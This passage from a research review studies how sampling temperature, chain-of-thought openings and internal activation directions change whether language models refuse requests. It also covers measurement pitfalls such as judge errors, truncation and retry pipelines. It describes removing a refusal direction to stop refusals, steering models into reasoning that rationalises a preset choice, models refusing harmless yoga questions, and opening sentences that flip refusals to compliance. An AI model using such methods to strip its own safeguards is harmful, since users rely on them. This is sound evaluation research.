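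| All samples at T = 1 | 32.7% | 48.7% |
| All samples at T = 2 | 28.9% | 41.4% |
| T = 2, same opening as greedy | 34.7% | 56.1% |
| T = 2, different refusal phrase | 24.8% | 26.3% |

Features unrelated to refusal hardly changed between T = 1 and T = 2, so the drop isn't just a general effect of unusual text. But samples that repeated the greedy opening had the same activations as the greedy answer, so temperature doesn't change the activations directly. The layer 27 feature was less than half as active in refusals that were worded differently, so it seems to track the standard phrasing at least as much as the decision to refuse.

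### What refusal-gated decoding adds

Refusal-gated decoding relies on these predictable openings. It compares the greedy answer with a list of known refusal openings, starting from the first token, and switches to sampling as soon as the answer no longer matches any of them.

At T = 2, checking the first few tokens of the greedy answer preserved 98.3% of greedy refusals on average, compared with 91.9% under ordinary sampling. Checking the whole greedy answer did no better, so the first few tokens contain nearly all the information that this kind of check can use.

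We can infer little from the 98.3% about how firmly the network favours refusing. When the system recognizes a refusal, it returns the greedy text without sampling, so randomness cannot change it.

The refusals that the check misses are more informative because they go through ordinary sampling. In Qwen2.5, the check missed about 20% of greedy refusals, and 21% of the samples for those prompts at T = 2 weren't refusals. In Llama, it missed only 2.5%, but 40% of the samples for those prompts weren't refusals. By comparison, when all greedy refusals went through ordinary sampling, about 9% changed to non-refusals in Qwen2.5 and about 8% in Llama. Refusals with unusual openings therefore seem more likely to change under sampling, perhaps because the model was already closer to answering.

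Howard's team found that only 31 of the seven models' 8,512 greedy refusals opened as if the model would help and then explicitly declined, usually about 22 tokens in. In 29 of the 31, the model declined before providing any of the requested content. For these models, a greedy answer that starts compliant seldom turns into a refusal.

### Which internal states cause the refusal?

Probes and similar readouts don't show which states cause a refusal. Howard's team writes that the logit lens result "does not identify a causal refusal decision point". To find the causes, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the answer changes.

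*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports the best-known experiment of this kind. In all 13 chat models Arditi's team tested, removing the refusal direction largely stopped refusals of harmful requests, and adding it produced refusals of harmless ones. With the direction added, for example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

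This shows that refusal depends on the direction, but it doesn't show when refusal is settled. The researchers changed the model's internal state at every token, including those of the answer, so the change could have had its effect after the first word. They also used only greedy decoding, so the results don't show how the direction affects refusals under random sampling.

*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) gives better evidence on timing because it changed only the model's internal states at prompt tokens. It studied seven cases in which a model refused a statement but not the corresponding question, and copied states from the question into the statement. Replacing the state at the last prompt token removed the refusal in four or five of the seven cases, depending on the layer. Replacing the states at the last 22 tokens removed it in all seven.

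In all seven cases, the state before the first word was enough to reverse the outcome, though this is a small sample from one model. The state at the last token alone was often not enough. The model can also use earlier prompt tokens while it writes, so a probe on the last token may predict a refusal that partly depends on information stored at those tokens.

A model can start with a refusal phrase without going on to refuse. In Kazei's experiments with factual questions, shifting Qwen3 1.7B's internal state at the last prompt token made it begin every answer with a refusal phrase. Only about a third of these answers became real refusals, the same rate as when the opening words were forced. On Gemma 2 2B, the strongest shift led to refusals in 87% of answers. These models are small and the questions weren't harmful, so the result may not carry over to safety refusals.

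Researchers disagree about which layers matter, even for the same model. In Llama 3.1 8B, Reblitz-Richardson found that swapping out harmful content reliably lowered an internal refusal score only below layer 15 of 32. By layer 16 the swap had no clear effect, which suggests that the refusal was already settled. In OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 7B, the swap still affected the score at the layers where Reblitz-Richardson measured refusal. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) looked for the weights most relevant to refusal in the same Llama model and selected mostly layers 1 to 6 and the final layer.

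These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the layer where a refusal is easiest to detect, the layer after which a swap stops working and the layers whose weights matter most could all be different. Refusal also seems to be spread over many parts of the network. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) replaced the output of single attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, at the last prompt token. No replacement reversed any of ten refusals of harmful requests, and the most effective ones reversed three of 49 refusals of harmless requests.

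The late layers may have more to do with how a model refuses. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) removed a direction linked to harmful requests at different layers of Gemma 2 9B. This had almost no effect on whether the model complied at layer 9, but it did have an effect from layer 20 on. At layer 31 it also changed the style of the answers, from first-person refusals such as "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous. A judge that looks for standard refusal phrases could count such a warning as compliance, even though the model gave no help.

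## When a model reasons first, where is refusal settled?

For some requests, a model that reasons first can decide whether to refuse or comply while it writes its chain of thought, and a different chain can reverse the outcome. Researchers have found such requests in four open models. Other requests get the same outcome whichever chain the model writes, and the model may decide those earlier.

For models that answer directly, Howard and colleagues could predict refusals under greedy decoding almost perfectly from the last token of the prompt. A reasoning model may sample hundreds of tokens between the prompt and its answer, so temperature can change the reasoning and thereby the decision to refuse.

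For one request r, the compliance probability becomes an average over chains:

c_r(T) = sum over chains h of P_T(h | r) × a_T(h)

P_T(h | r) is the probability that the model writes chain h at temperature T, and a_T(h) is the probability that it complies after writing that chain. Suppose 30% of a model's chains always lead to compliance and the other 70% always lead to refusal. Random sampling in the answer then affects only its wording, but a higher temperature could still change the compliance rate by changing how often the model writes chains that lead to compliance.

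### Five chains, with five answers each

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) measured how much whether a model refuses depends on its chain of thought. Three of the four models tested were distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate a larger model. DeepSeek distilled a Llama 8B and a Qwen 7B from its reasoning model R1, and Alibaba distilled Qwen3 8B from a larger Qwen3. OpenAI trained the fourth, GPT-OSS 20B, by reinforcement learning, which included training it to reason about safety policies in its chain of thought.

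The researchers collected 1,946 requests from five benchmarks, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For this test they added 500 more borderline requests, because some models, especially GPT-OSS, refused so many of the original ones. Each model wrote five reasoning chains per request and five answers per chain, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

A judge gave every refusal a score of 0 and every other answer a score of up to 1, depending on how specific and convincing it was. The judge saw the request and the final answer but not the chain of thought. It was a copy of GPT-OSS 20B, which means that model graded its own answers.

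Yamaguchi and colleagues then compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores for a request with the standard deviation of the five scores that follow a single chain, averaged over the five chains. If every answer after one chain scores 0 and every answer after another scores 1, the chain fully determines the score, and the standard deviation is 0.5 over all the answers but 0 within each chain.

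| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, all answers | Standard deviation, same chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled Llama 8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek distilled Qwen 7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the reasoning chain reduced the average standard deviation of scores by 93% in GPT-OSS, about half in the two DeepSeek models and 38% in Qwen3. Once GPT-OSS has written its chain, sampling the answer adds almost no variation. But its scores varied little to begin with. Their average standard deviation was 0.045, the same as if 9% of requests scored 0 or 1 with equal probability and the rest never varied.

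Variances would give a cleaner split than standard deviations, because they add up. For a yes-or-no outcome,

total variance = average variance within chains + variance between the chains' compliance rates

If half the chains lead to compliance 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, the total variance is 0.25, with 0.16 within chains and 0.09 between them. The chain accounts for 36% of the variance, but fixing it lowers the standard deviation by only 20%, from 0.5 to 0.4, so in this respect the table understates the chain's influence.

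Small samples have the opposite effect. Suppose a model complies with a request 5% of the time whichever chain it writes. Most sets of five answers would contain no compliant answer, so their standard deviation would be zero. Averaged over all such sets, the standard deviation would be only a little more than half that of all 25 answers together. The halving in the DeepSeek models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The drop in GPT-OSS is too large for small samples alone to explain, because with yes-or-no scores they can't lower the average standard deviation by more than about 60%.

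Individual requests give better evidence for the distilled models. For one request about identity theft, the distilled Llama produced five chains, and the ten answers sampled after each chain all got the same score. The scores for the five chains were 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. If each answer were an independent coin toss, all ten answers after a single chain would agree about once in 500 tries, and agreement after all five chains would almost never happen.

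Yamaguchi and colleagues warn that even if a request's outcome never varies, the model may still have settled it during its chain of thought.

### How early in the chain

To find where the outcome is settled, the researchers randomly picked 32 requests for the distilled Llama and 32 for GPT-OSS from those where the reasoning chain clearly affected the outcome. For these requests, the standard deviation was at least 0.43 over all answers but at most 0.03 among answers from the same chain. The researchers cut each chain off after no sentences, one sentence, two sentences and so on, and had the model complete the reasoning and the answer ten times from each cut. If the ten completions agree from some point on, the text up to that point has settled the outcome.

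The variation fell sharply near the start of the chain in the distilled Llama, in many cases after a single sentence, but shrank gradually over the whole chain in GPT-OSS. Reblitz-Richardson likewise writes that GPT-OSS can reason its way into or out of a refusal.

Each model was tested on its own set of requests, which weakens the comparison. The examples published for the distilled Llama include identity theft and a fake news story meant to cause panic. Those for GPT-OSS include a social media post arguing that surrogacy should be banned. Whatever its training, a model may take longer to decide whether to refuse a borderline request like the surrogacy post. The models also differ in size, and Yamaguchi and colleagues say they can't attribute the contrast to training alone.

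The average could also decline smoothly if refusals switch abruptly in individual chains, but at different points in each. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut chains off in a similar way on mathematics, logic and science questions and found that a single sentence often took the model from no clear answer to its final one. This usually happened 43% to 68% of the way through the chain in GPT-OSS 20B, depending on the questions, and 13% to 23% of the way through in Gemma 4 26B. The few individual GPT-OSS chains that Yamaguchi's team plotted look gradual, but each point rests on only ten completions.

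### Openings that decide the outcome

Since one sentence often settled the outcome in the distilled Llama, Yamaguchi's team tested different opening sentences. They started the model's chain with a given sentence and sampled 15 completions. For the identity theft request, five similarly worded restatements of the request led to average scores of 0.00, 0.07, 0.18, 0.87 and 0.98. The lowest-scoring opening described someone asking how to commit the crime, while the highest-scoring one presented the crime as a puzzle the model was trying to work out.

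The same openings had broadly similar effects in DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, with averages of 0.13 and 1.00 for these two. Both models were trained on R1's reasoning chains, so they may have learned the same associations between openings and outcomes. The researchers didn't test R1 itself.

Temperature could have a large effect on a decision like this. Both openings begin "Okay, so" and then diverge, and the choice between them is much like the choice between "Sorry" and "Sure". Suppose the puzzle opening is one logit behind the other at the word where they diverge, and that the model complies after the puzzle opening and refuses after the other. It would then comply about 3% of the time at T = 0.3, 16% at T = 0.6 and 27% at T = 1. A researcher who measured the refusal margin at the first token of the output would miss this effect, because neither opening is a refusal.

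*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found that the start of the chain matters in DeepSeek's distilled models. Forcing the chain to begin with a single safety-related word cut the rate of unsafe answers from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama version and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the Qwen version. Without forcing, these models nearly always began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse. So in ordinary use, the first token seldom separates refusals from compliance, and the words just after it probably separate them better.

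The same study reports that a refusal signal in the reasoning models' activations is weaker at the first generated token than in ordinary chat models from the same families. Some of that gap is expected, because at that token the chat model is starting to write a refusal while the reasoning model is writing "Okay".

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in reasoning models that do poorly on safety tests, a refusal score read from the activations stays high during the reasoning, then drops at the last few tokens before the answer. Qwen3's thinking models showed little or no drop. The drop seems to depend on the reasoning, because it was smaller when the researchers cut the reasoning short. So the reasoning could settle the outcome before the score drops.

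The text of a chain also doesn't reliably predict the answer. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a safety classifier to label the R1 models' chains and answers separately. On StrongREJECT requests, an unsafe answer followed 4% of the safe chains and 61% of the unsafe ones. The other unsafe chains ended in a safe answer, sometimes because the model corrected itself. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that in DeepSeek's distilled Llama, the internal activations and the written chain both help maintain a refusal, so neither alone accounts for it.

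### Choices that can be read before the reasoning

A study of how models decide whether to call an outside tool, such as a weather service, suggests an earlier moment. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of two open reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B, and tested them on two benchmarks of tool-use decisions.

Before the model began reasoning, the best probes predicted its eventual choice with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Accuracy dipped when the model was about 5% of the way through its reasoning, then rose to nearly perfect by the end. The choice the probes predicted before the reasoning matched the one they predicted at its end more than 80% of the time.

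The researchers also tested whether the model's activations cause its choice to call a tool. They took the average difference in activations between cases where the model called a tool and cases where it didn't, then added or subtracted that difference while the model ran. This changed 7% to 79% of the choices, depending on the model and benchmark. Doing the same with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of them.

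When steering changed a choice, the chain of thought often included a justification for it. In one example, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3 explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it generated reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer that a model fixes before its chain begins and adds reasoning for afterwards.

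The steering results are weaker evidence about timing than the probes. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the direction from activations before the chain of thought, but they also applied it while the model was writing, so steering could have worked by changing the reasoning. Qwen3's results suggest that it partly did, because steering had more effect when the model reasoned. On one benchmark, the strongest setting made Qwen3 drop a tool call in 49% of cases with reasoning and 18% without, and add one in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without.

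### How both findings can be true

Yamaguchi and colleagues compare several reasoning chains for the same request, while the probe study compares different requests. The model's activations before the chain begins don't depend on the later sampling draws, so a probe at that point must give the same prediction for every chain from a given request. It therefore can't explain why one chain ends in refusal and another in compliance.

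A probe can still score very well when the chain of thought settles many of the cases. Suppose a model always calls a tool for 35 of 100 requests, never does for another 35, and has a 50% chance of doing so for the remaining 30, with the outcome settled during its reasoning. A probe that output these probabilities exactly would have an AUROC of 0.955, and its best predictions would be right 85% of the time. Both figures are in the range that Esakkiraja's team found.

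The prompt probably settles the clear cases, while the reasoning settles many of the close ones. GPT-OSS 20B, the only model in both studies, fits this reasonably well. Its tool choices were also predictable before it began reasoning, but the early readings matched those at the end of the reasoning less often than in the other two models. This would be expected if its choices changed during the reasoning.

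Deciding whether to call a tool is different from deciding whether to refuse, so this doesn't establish that reasoning models settle clear refusals before the chain of thought. Whether to call a tool depends largely on whether the prompt lists a suitable one, and a probe might simply detect that listing. Refusal is also trained separately, and in GPT-OSS that training includes consulting safety policies during the chain. A direct test would train a probe on activations from before the chain and check whether it predicts the share of chains that end in refusal, including for requests the model refuses only some of the time.

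Training can also change where refusal is settled. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, trained six reasoning models to refuse harmful requests before writing a chain of thought. In DeepSeek's distilled Llama, the share of StrongREJECT requests that the model did not refuse fell from 52.9% to 7.1%. A finding about where refusal is settled in one model may therefore not hold for its next version.

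### What a flat profile would mean for a reasoning model

For a reasoning model, a flat temperature profile is compatible with a decision at any stage. If 30% of the chains lead to compliance at T = 0.6 and a different set making up 30% does so at T = 1, the compliance rate doesn't change, even though the chain determines every outcome. Measuring the two standard deviations at each temperature would narrow down the possibilities:

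| Where the outcome is settled | Standard deviation, all answers | Standard deviation, same chain |
|---|---|---|
| By the prompt | Near zero | Near zero |
| In the chain, always with the same result | Near zero | Near zero |
| In the chain, with results that vary | High | Near zero |
| In the answer | High | About as high |

The first two rows look identical, so telling them apart requires changing the chain, not just resampling it. One crude way to do that is to remove the chain. Chen's team found that DeepSeek's distilled models were much safer without a chain, and Jiang and colleagues made R1 models safer by forcing them to start with an empty one. So in these models, the chain makes compliance more likely on average. But an empty chain is an unusual input for a model trained to reason, so the model's answers may not show what it had settled on before an ordinary chain.

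Jiang's team also varied the temperature in DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, and reports that safety fell as temperature rose. For the Qwen model, the share of requests with five safe answers out of five dropped from 30% to less than 20% at T = 1.2. Requiring five safe answers makes this measure sensitive to variation, like a best-of-5 rate, so it could fall a lot with only a small change in the average share of safe answers. Changing top-p or top-k made little difference.

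Yamaguchi's team separated the effect on the chain of thought from the effect on the answer, but only at T = 0.6. Jiang's team did not separate them, and neither did Broadwater, who tested GPT-OSS 20B at up to T = 0.8.

Repeating the five-by-five experiment at several temperatures would fill this gap, especially if the model generated the chains at one temperature and the answers at another. That is possible with open models, but many closed reasoning models don't let users change the temperature. In GPT-OSS, the outcome varies so little at T = 0.6 once the chain is fixed that moderate changes to the answer's temperature would probably have almost no effect. Changes to the chain's temperature could matter much more, particularly for borderline requests where different chains already lead to different outcomes.

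## What can create or hide a temperature effect?

Rounding errors, mistakes by the judge, incoherent text, truncation, automatic retries and ignored settings can change how measured compliance varies with temperature. Temperature seems to change average compliance by only a few percentage points, so a small distortion can hide a real effect or create a false one.

### Greedy answers that vary

Greedy decoding should always give the same answer to the same request, but in practice it often doesn't, because of rounding. Computers store a neural network's numbers to a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first and then 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

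Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the changes in the order of addition to batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. With a large batch, each core of the chip can calculate whole sums by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial results. The logits for one request can therefore depend slightly on how many other requests the server is processing. Thinking Machines Lab points out that running exactly the same batch again gives exactly the same numbers, which is evidence against the common explanation that the changes come from cores finishing in a random order.

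To measure the effect, the lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under greedy decoding. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation and describes a similar mode for SGLang, a program for running models.

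A rounding error can change a greedy choice only if the top two tokens are almost tied. When a model answers directly, its opening words largely settle whether it refuses, and the top candidates for those words are seldom almost tied. Of the 8,512 greedy refusals Howard and colleagues examined, only 23 opened differently enough on a later run that a check for refusal phrases no longer flagged them. Rounding errors probably affect reasoning models more. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early in a chain of thought can lead to quite different chains, and that the number and type of chips also affect greedy answers.

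Larsen checked how often five greedy runs gave identical text. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text for 73.4% of the 876 requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 17.6%. Most of the differences didn't affect the label. Qwen's text varied on 722 requests, but only 72 of those (10%) got more than one label. For Llama, about 19% of the requests with varying text got more than one label.

There is no obvious reason for rounding to favour compliance over refusal, so it should add noise to the average compliance rate without making it rise or fall with temperature. But rounding does affect flip rates. In Larsen's results, flips were about two fifths as common at T = 0 as at T = 1, so part of the instability at T = 1 might have occurred without any random sampling. A researcher who assumed that greedy answers never vary would attribute all of that instability to temperature.

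### A judge whose errors change with temperature

Let a be the true compliance rate. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of compliant answers that the judge correctly labels as compliant. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of other answers that the judge wrongly labels as compliant. Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that a researcher should expect to measure:

expected measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 - a)

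If the judge has the same error rates at every temperature, the measured change in compliance will be smaller than the true change. When compliance rises, the judge misses some of the additional compliant responses, and there are fewer non-compliant responses for it to mislabel as compliant. The measured change is therefore the true change multiplied by TPR - FPR, where TPR is the share of compliant responses that the judge labels compliant and FPR is the share of non-compliant responses that it labels compliant. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a true rise of 3 percentage points would appear as a rise of 2.4.

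Errors that vary with temperature can create a slope from nothing. Suppose a model complies with 5% of requests at every temperature, and the judge always catches 90% of the compliant answers. But as the temperature rises, the model words its refusals more oddly, and the judge mistakes more of them for compliance:

| Temperature | True rate | FPR | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 5% | 1% | 5.5% |
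| T = 1 | 5% | 2% | 6.4% |
| T = 2 | 5% | 4% | 8.3% |

The measured rate rises by almost 3 points, about as large as many published effects. False positives matter so much because 95% of the answers aren't compliant. Raising the false positive rate by one point therefore adds 0.95 points to the measured rate, while lowering the true positive rate by one point removes only 0.05.

A judge with high overall accuracy can still produce different measured rates for two systems whose true rates are equal. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. The same kind of judge error could create an apparent difference between two temperatures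 of one model.

Judges that search for stock refusal phrases are especially vulnerable. Howard and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5's answers to harmful requests that it had refused under greedy decoding. Stock openings such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" made up 75.8% of its refusals at T = 1 but 51.1% at T = 2. Other refusals began with phrases such as "I would advise against". If a judge had counted every answer without a stock opening as compliance, it would have found a steep rise:

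| | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without a stock refusal opening | 27.5% | 38.3% | 52.7% |
| Coherent non-refusals, according to the panel of judge models | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |

Taking the panel's labels as correct, the false positive rate of the phrase search doubles from 24% to 49%.

Even a good judge may label the same text inconsistently. Larsen looked at requests that got five identical greedy answers, where any difference in labels must come from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It gave mixed labels to the answers for one of 643 such requests with Llama and nine of 154 with Qwen 2.5. Across all temperatures, its labels differed for 0.44% of pairs of identical answers from Llama and 3.61% of those from Qwen. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed to the inconsistency.

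At T = 0, 81 of Qwen's 876 requests flipped, and at least nine of those flips came from the judge alone. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the rest of Qwen's answers, it would account for about 51 of the 81. This estimate is rough because requests with identical answers may be easier or harder to judge than others. But it suggests that Qwen's own decisions could be much more stable at T = 0 than its flip rate implies, and that the true increase in flips with temperature could be steeper than measured.

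Changing the judge can affect the measured compliance rate more than changing the temperature. Two judges labelled the same set of about 35,000 answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 5.6% of them compliant, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 8.3%. If a researcher used one judge for the low-temperature answers and the other for the high-temperature ones, the switch alone could produce a 2.7-point difference.

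### Gibberish that passes for an answer

At high temperatures, a model can produce more degenerate text than real answers. Howard and colleagues first sampled Llama 3.1 8B with its default top-p of 0.9, and their detector marked 70.5% of the answers as degenerate at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2. They note that refusal judges label such text unreliably.

How a study counts these answers can determine which way the curve slopes. Suppose 20% of a model's coherent answers comply at every temperature, and 70.5% of all its answers at T = 1.5 are gibberish:

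| Treatment of gibberish | Measured compliance at T = 1.5 |
|---|---|
| Counted as refusal | 5.9% |
| Left out | 20% |
| Counted as compliance | 76.4% |

Counting gibberish as refusal may partly explain the low compliance rate that Larsen found at T = 1. A search for refusal phrases would instead raise the measured compliance rate, because gibberish rarely contains "I'm sorry".

Excluding gibberish can bias the result if compliant answers are longer than refusals, because a longer answer has more chances to go wrong. Suppose each token has a 0.5% chance of sending the text into gibberish, refusals are 20 tokens long and compliant answers are 500. About 90% of the refusals would stay coherent, but only 8% of the compliant answers would. If the model began a compliant answer 20% of the time, compliance would make up only about 2% of the coherent answers. The user would get fewer usable answers,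 but the model wouldn't have become more inclined to refuse.

Limiting answer length reduces this problem. If the researcher stopped every answer after 128 tokens, 53% of the compliant answers would stay coherent, and these would make up about 13% of all coherent answers. Larsen allowed 512 tokens and Howard's team allowed 128, so the same amount of derailment could affect their results differently.

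### Truncation that mutes the temperature

Truncation prevents most gibberish, but it can also remove the tokens that would have started a compliant answer. In the two-token model with a refusal margin of 2, a top-p of 0.8 removes "Sure" whenever "Sorry" has at least 80% of the probability, so the model can't comply.

| Temperature | Compliance, no truncation | Top-p applied after temperature | Top-p applied before temperature |
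|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 1 | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 1.5 | 21% | 21% | 0% |
| T = 2 | 27% | 27% | 0% |

Truncating after applying temperature turns a smooth rise into a jump, in this case at about T = 1.44. A test that stopped at T = 1 would find no effect, while one that compared T = 1 with T = 1.5 would find a larger effect than without truncation. If the software truncates first, it uses the probabilities at T = 1, where "Sorry" has 88%, so it drops "Sure" at every temperature and the probability of "Sure" stays at zero.

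Real tests use settings that differ enough for this to matter. Howard and colleagues used a top-p of 0.8 for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5, but 0.95 for Qwen3.8 and the Gemma models. With a top-p of 0.95 applied after temperature, the request in the table would start getting compliant answers at about T = 0.68. Two models with identical logits could therefore seem to respond quite differently to temperature. Larsen turned off both top-p and top-k, which avoids this problem but makes gibberish more likely.

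Howard's team reasonably used each model's recommended settings, since many people will run the models that way. But the resulting curves describe each model together with its truncation rule, so they are weak evidence about the logits alone.

### Refusals that a pipeline throws away

Automated tests often require answers in a fixed format. If a model refuses without using that format, the software may discard the refusal as an error and resend the prompt.

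This may have happened in an experiment by Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that most participants obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks. Pihlakas and Dagohoy put 11 open models in the participant's role, with 12 shock buttons, and tested each model 30 times under each of eight conditions.

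The model had to begin each reply with "PRESSED" or "REFUSE". If the software couldn't find a decision in the reply, it deleted the reply from the conversation and asked again. After ten invalid replies to the same instruction, it ended the trial. Depending on the condition, 33% to 62% of GPT-OSS 120B's replies were invalid, compared with none of Qwen 2.5 7B's. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that most invalid replies were refusals, but they haven't checked this.

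If they are right, the retries would raise measured compliance. Let c be the chance that a reply complies in the correct format and b the chance that it is invalid. If the replies are independent, the chance that the software eventually records compliance is

c × (1 - b^10) / (1 - b)

Suppose 30% of replies comply, 20% refuse in the correct format and 50% refuse in the wrong format. The software would record compliance 60% of the time, twice the rate among single replies, because it counts only replies in the correct format.

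Retrying invalid replies can also inflate a temperature effect. Suppose a test allows ten attempts to get a valid reply, and under greedy decoding a model always refuses in the wrong format. Apart from rounding differences, it would give the same invalid reply ten times, and the trial would end without compliance. If 5% of its replies complied at T = 1 and the other 95% were still invalid refusals, the chance of compliance within ten attempts would be about 40%. The retries would make a 5-point rise in the single-attempt compliance rate look like a 40-point rise.

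Invalid replies can also be miscounted as refusals. Pihlakas and Dagohoy counted a trial that ended after ten invalid replies as a firm refusal. Under one condition, 11 of the 30 trials with GPT-OSS 120B ended this way. If a higher temperature made the model break the format for reasons unrelated to refusing, this rule would make it look more cautious.

The software could also misread replies. When a reply doesn't begin with one of the expected words, the software searches for "pressed" before it searches for "refuse", so it would record "That button must not be pressed" as compliance. This might happen more often at a higher temperature, where wording varies more. The experiment shows how such a pipeline could distort a comparison across temperatures, but it doesn't show how often this happens because it didn't vary the temperature.

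### Models that ignore or reject the setting

Comparing a model's compliance across temperatures also reveals little about temperature's effect if the model ignores the setting, as Gemini 3.6 Flash does. Including such models in an average makes the effect look smaller. If compliance rose by 4 points in each of two models and two others ignored the setting, the average rise across the four would be 2 points.

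An error message, like the one from Claude Opus 4.7, is safer because the researcher can see that the test failed. But some programs might respond to the error by removing the temperature setting and resending the request, which would also make it look as if temperature had no effect when it was never tested.

Developers should run models such as GPT-6 without a temperature setting when the model reasons. A researcher could turn reasoning off, where the model allows it, and vary the temperature, but the results would apply only to answers given without reasoning. Comparing those answers with ones given after reasoning would mix the effect of temperature with the effect of reasoning.

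A researcher can check whether a system ignores the temperature setting by asking for something harmless with many possible answers, such as a random first name, a hundred times at T = 0 and a hundred times at T = 1. If the answers are equally varied at both settings, the system is probably ignoring the temperature, and a flat compliance curve from it is not evidence about how temperature affects refusal.

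## How should a test be designed to detect a small effect?

To detect a change of two or three percentage points, a test usually needs thousands of answers at each temperature. Sending the same requests at every temperature lowers that number, and so does choosing requests that the model doesn't always refuse. Supporting a claim that temperature has no effect requires a separate calculation.

### Choosing what to measure

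A researcher can ask whether the model complies more often on average, whether its compliance rate on individual requests changes, or whether it complies at least once in K attempts on more requests. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining the quantity precisely before comparing rates. The choice determines how to divide a fixed number of answers among requests. Measuring the average requires many requests with a few answers each, while detecting changes on individual requests requires many answers to each one.

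Estimating a best-of-K rate requires at least K answers per request at every temperature, and more answers make the estimate steadier. Suppose a model complies in 3 of 50 answers to a request. A random selection of 10 of the 50 would include at least one of those 3 about half the time, so the estimated best-of-10 rate for that request is about 50%.

The researcher also has to decide which requests the conclusion should cover. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise from a model's varying answers to the same question and noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces only the first kind. A researcher can ignore the second kind only if the conclusion is limited to the requests tested, such as 50 that a particular company cares about.

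### How many answers a test needs

Broadwater's first test found failure rates of 5.5% at T = 0 and 7.6% at T = 1. Researchers usually plan a test to have 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real effect of the assumed size four times out of five, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. If every answer is independent, the number needed at each temperature is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 × (p1 × q1 + p2 × q2) / (p2 - p1)^2

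p1 and p2 are the two rates, and q is 1 - p. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 5.5% and 7.6%, n is about 2,170. A test with 200 answers at each temperature would detect the same rise only about 14% of the time.

The answers would be independent only if each came from a different request, so this design would need about 4,340 requests. That many good requests are hard to find, and Larsen had only 876.

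Sending the same requests at both temperatures is more efficient. Some requests are much more likely than others to get compliance, and a paired comparison removes that difference because each request serves as its own baseline. With n requests and m answers to each at each temperature, the variance of the estimated average change is

variance = (1/n) × [Var(d) + E(p1 × q1 + p2 × q2)/m]

p1 and p2 are the probabilities that the model complies with a given request at the two temperatures, d is the true change in compliance between those temperatures, and E is the average over requests. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) derives the same formula for comparing two models.

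Suppose the true changes have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so Var(d) is 0.01, and p × q averages 0.08 at each temperature. With 300 requests and 20 answers per request at each temperature, the variance of the estimated average change is (0.01 + 0.16/20)/300, or 0.00006. The standard error is the square root, 0.77 percentage points. The smallest change the test would detect with 80% power is 2.8 standard errors, or 2.2 points.

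The table shows other ways to spend the same 6,000 answers per temperature:

| Requests | Answers to each, per temperature | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 3.9 points |
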